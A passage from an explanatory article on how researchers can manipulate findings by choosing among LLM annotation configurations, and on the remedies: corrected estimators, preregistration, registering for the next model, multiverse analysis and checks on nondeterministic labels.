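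Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add a second layer of correction. Ordinary annotators label a random sample of the texts, and an expert reviews a random subset of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the LLM's. In one simulated scenario with 50,000 texts, annotators label about 5,000 and the expert reviews a quarter of those. In simulations and a test based on Wikipedia comments, the method lowered the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, when the annotators' labels contained useful information.

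The method works only if the expert also sees some texts on which the annotators agree. A team that sends only disagreements to the expert will never discover a mistake that both annotators made.

### Choosing an estimator

Baumann and colleagues recommend the human-only estimate or CDI when false positives are the main concern, as with a claim to a new discovery.

Researchers who worry more about missed effects would do better with a corrected estimator and a looser significance threshold than with the uncorrected mix that the paper suggests. In the invented study with 500 human labels per group, raising the threshold from 5% to 20% would increase the chance of finding a 5-point difference from 67% to 87%. The false positive rate would be high, at 20%, but researchers would know it in advance and could report it. The uncorrected mix had a higher rate in Baumann's tests, and researchers can't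 tell what its rate is on new data.

The paper's advice on false positives is contradictory. Its table of recommendations ranks the human-only estimate ahead of every LLM-based technique on Type I error, but with 100 labels the human-only estimate had a rate of 10% and CDI had 5%. The paper's summary may explain this, because it compares the 10% only with LLM-based methods that miss fewer than 80% of real effects, and CDI with 100 labels presumably missed more. If so, CDI had the fewest false positives, but the human-only estimate balanced false positives against missed effects better. It is also unclear how much of CDI's result is due to the estimator itself, since the team ran CDI only with active sampling and never ran DSL with active sampling.

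With fewer than about 200 human labels, the human-only estimate is safer. It may detect few effects, but its wide confidence intervals make its imprecision obvious. With several hundred labels, a much larger corpus and an accurate LLM, DSL will probably be more precise, especially for common categories. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends combining labels from several prompts and models before the correction, and cites work by Ludwig and coauthors in which more reliable LLM labels brought larger gains.

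A researcher can check how much precision the correction adds by comparing the standard errors of the corrected and human-only estimates. Running both and reporting whichever is significant would bring back the problem the correction is meant to solve, so the choice of estimator belongs in the preregistration.

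## Fixing the choices in advance and reporting every configuration

A researcher who chooses an estimator after seeing the results gets two or three chances at a significant finding, and many more if they choose the configuration that way too. Suppose the first prompt shows no difference between Conservative and Labour manifestos. The researcher rewords it, tries another model, and stops when the p-value drops below 0.05. The article then describes only the final model and prompt, which both look sensible. Rerunning that configuration would probably give the same result, so it wouldn't expose the problem.

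A researcher could do something similar with human annotators by changing their instructions or hiring different people. Another LLM run costs very little, but repeating the work with people is too expensive to be practical on a large scale, as Baumann and colleagues point out.

### How often the wanted result is available

Baumann's team measured the room for manipulation with feasibility rates, each of which is the share of hypotheses for which at least one tested configuration gives a particular wrong conclusion. With all 18 models, they could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses without an effect. They could hide 98.1% of the real effects and reverse the sign of 68.3%.

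These rates include results from some very weak models. Random labels miss 93% of real effects, so it is easy to hide an effect with a 1-billion-parameter model, but a reviewer might question that choice of model. In *Language Model Hacking*, Card suspects that the easiest way to get a wanted result is to try a range of weaker models. With only the seven best models, the rates were 69.7% for false positives and 68.1% for hidden effects.

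The table also gives the results when the wrong conclusion has to appear under two prompts with the same model, or under two models with the same prompt.

| Configurations allowed | False positive | False positive in a chosen direction | Effect hidden | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 94% | 71–83% | 98% | 68% |
| All 18 models, two prompts agree | 89% | 55–68% | 96% | 47% |
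| Seven best models | 70% | 38–43% | 68% | 20% |
| Seven best, two prompts agree | 59% | 29–34% | 61% | 13% |
| Seven best, two models agree | 61% | 31–35% | 62% | 15% |

Researchers usually want an effect in a particular direction, which is harder to get. With the seven best models, they could get one for about 40% of the hypotheses without an effect. The abstract's claim that "virtually anything can be presented as statistically significant" is therefore too strong for researchers who use only good models, although 40% is still alarming.

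Requiring two configurations to agree helps surprisingly little, partly because the researcher can search for a pair that agrees. With seven models and five prompts, there are 70 pairs of configurations that share a model and 105 that share a prompt.

The other reason is that configurations tend to fail on the same hypotheses. On average, the seven best models gave false positives for about 27% of the hypotheses without an effect. If their errors were independent, four configurations would give a feasibility rate of about 70%, and 35 would give almost 100%.

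Agreement between two configurations is stronger evidence if the researcher has to name them in advance. The false positive rate for the pair then can't be higher than the rate for either one alone.

### What to register and what to report

Baumann and colleagues distinguish LLM hacking from p-hacking because it changes the data rather than the analysis. Card disagrees. He sees labelling with an LLM as a kind of analysis, which would make LLM hacking a special case of p-hacking. The main remedy is the same either way: preregistration, which means publishing the plan before running the analysis. Baumann's team wants the plan to include:

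- the hypotheses and statistical tests
- the criteria for choosing models and prompts
- the decoding parameters
- any planned sensitivity analyses, which repeat the analysis under other choices.

Afterwards, they want researchers to report:

- every model, version, prompt and parameter setting they tried, including the ones they dropped
- how they chose among them
- the human and LLM labels, along with the analysis code
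- the full spread of p-values and effect sizes across configurations.

They advise reviewers to be suspicious of a study that reports a single configuration without justifying it. Reviewers can also check whether the article reports everything in the registered plan, and whether the chosen model was available when the researcher registered. They would also do well to request the models' raw answers, which Card guesses may contain clues that the extracted labels don't.

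Researchers who preregister can still improve a prompt on hand-labelled texts, as long as they do so before running the regression. Desai and colleagues found that eight of the 27 papers in their review had refined prompts by informal trial and error. The danger is judging a prompt by the final result instead of by its accuracy.

Of the 2,143 papers screened, which dated from 2022 to September 2025, only those 27 prompted an LLM to measure a social concept. They fell well short of the reporting list. Many left out the exact prompt, the model version or the decoding settings, and only four explained how they turned the model's answers into labels. Six reported no validation for at least one task. Nearly all of these papers predate Baumann's, so they can't show whether the recommendations have had any effect.

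The plan should also include a rule for refusals and unusable answers, which is easy to leave out. Among the reviewed studies, one team discarded texts that triggered a content filter, and another asked the model again until it gave a number. If posts by one political group trigger the filter more often, discarding them could distort a comparison between groups.

### What preregistration can't prevent

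Baumann and colleagues infer the value of preregistration from the feasibility rates. They did not compare preregistered studies with others or test whether researchers stick to their plans. The inference is reasonable, since a researcher who sticks to the configuration they preregistered can't pick another after seeing the results.

A configuration fixed in advance can still give a wrong result by accident. A researcher who commits to one of the seven best models without trying any others would get a false positive for about 27% of the hypotheses without an effect. That is much lower than the 70% someone could reach by searching through configurations, but still more than five times the nominal 5%. To get closer to 5%, the researcher also needs human labels and an estimator that uses them properly.

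Preregistration also protects less when the data already exist. A researcher who has the corpus and access to a public model can try fifty prompts, register the one that gave the desired result, and then run it as if for the first time.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose getting around this by having researchers commit to a configuration before the model exists. Researchers work out the procedure on current models and preregister it, along with criteria for which future models are eligible. They then run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The criteria might include model families, a price range and a minimum benchmark score, and they have to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies.

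The team tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before capable LLMs were widely available, so the correct share was 0%. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. A configuration counted as successful manipulation if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

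The team tried 11 configurations, some with leading wording, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. On the peer reviews, 23 combinations of model and configuration gave the false result, and 17 of these (73.9%) failed to do so on the next model. On the food diaries, 32 of 44 (72.7%) failed. The team also followed its own protocol, registering on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven configurations had worked on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

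The food diary result is weaker than it looks. A model choosing at random for each pair would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Its false results would therefore fail to recur 69% of the time, close to the 73% the team found. Statistical significance would require 59%, and only two of the 44 false results reached that level. Neither reached it again on the next model, but two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion.

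The peer reviews provide better evidence. About 12% of all combinations gave a false result, compared with 26% of those whose configuration had just produced one on the previous model. So manipulation carries over to some extent, but the protocol still blocked most of it.

Thomas and colleagues also considered how a researcher might get around the protocol. Registering the configuration that had worked best so far still failed at least 60% of the time. Someone could secretly register many plans and publish only the one that worked, but registries make this harder because AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and OSF eventually makes every plan public. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan offers little protection, because four of the six models released after the team's registration still gave a false result under at least one configuration.

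The protocol's drawbacks are modest. During the study period, the median wait for the next eligible model was about ten days, and the protocol detected real effects about as often as repeating the analysis on the same model did.

The protocol would still miss a mistake that most models share. If current models overcount right-wing sentences in Conservative manifestos, the next one may well do the same. The protocol therefore works best alongside a human-labelled sample, which researchers can use to correct the new model's errors. Neither of the team's tasks involved comparing groups in a regression, so it is unclear how often a manipulated group difference would carry over to a new model.

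### Running every reasonable configuration

Multiverse analysis means running the analysis under every reasonable configuration and reporting all the results. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) uses "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data, code and model, and "robustness" for keeping the data but changing the model. Multiverse analysis tests whether a result is robust, while publishing the code and labels helps others check only whether it is replicable, which a manipulated result can be.

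Baumann and colleagues see this approach as promising but leave its feasibility to future work. Card doubts that anyone can define "all reasonable" configurations, and he worries about the cost of running orders of magnitude more experiments.

Running every configuration seems manageable if researchers use a sample. Seven models with five prompts each would produce 35 million labels on a million tweets, almost three times as many as in Baumann's entire experiment, but only 350,000 on a random 10,000 of those tweets. A sample of that size is enough to show whether the answer depends heavily on the configuration, though not to detect very small effects.

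Card's other objection is harder to answer. Thomas and colleagues similarly point out that researchers choose which robustness checks to run and report, so they can pick favorable ones. A researcher could fill the list with near-identical prompts that all give the wanted result. Registering the list in advance helps, as does taking prompts from earlier studies instead of writing them all for the new study.

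A wide spread of estimates is a good reason to distrust a result, but researchers still have to check a result with a narrow spread against human labels. Card says that in the parallel study by Yang, Xu and colleagues, the estimates from different models were generally clustered, with some extreme outliers. A multiverse analysis would expose a researcher who had reported one of the outliers, but not an error shared by the whole cluster. In the invented study, if every model overcounted by about 10 points in the same group, all 35 configurations would show a difference that doesn't exist.

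### When the same configuration gives different labels

Even a single registered configuration can produce more than one set of labels, because a temperature of 0 doesn't prevent differences in rounding. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) explains that the chips that run LLMs can add the same numbers in a different order each time. The order slightly changes the rounded total, and when two labels have almost equal probabilities, that small difference can change which label the model outputs.

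*GYROval* (2026) describes a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, which affects the calculations. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. But such software can cut a server's capacity by about a third, and hosted services don't currently guarantee identical answers. One-word labels should vary less than long answers, and they should vary mostly when the text is borderline.

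*Dating the Model* (2026) shows that the current date can affect a model's output. Hidden instructions to the model can include the date, so the same request may give different labels next month.

A registered temperature may not take effect. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, accepts the same request. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. Thomas and colleagues used OpenRouter for all their models, so some of their high-temperature configurations may have been no different from the standard ones.

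Researchers who need exact repeatability can run an open-weight model on their own hardware and keep the software unchanged. Those who use a hosted model can save its raw answers and have it label a few hundred texts twice to see how many labels change. The plan should also fix the number of runs and how to combine them. Otherwise, a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.06 can run the same configuration again to try to get one below 0.05.
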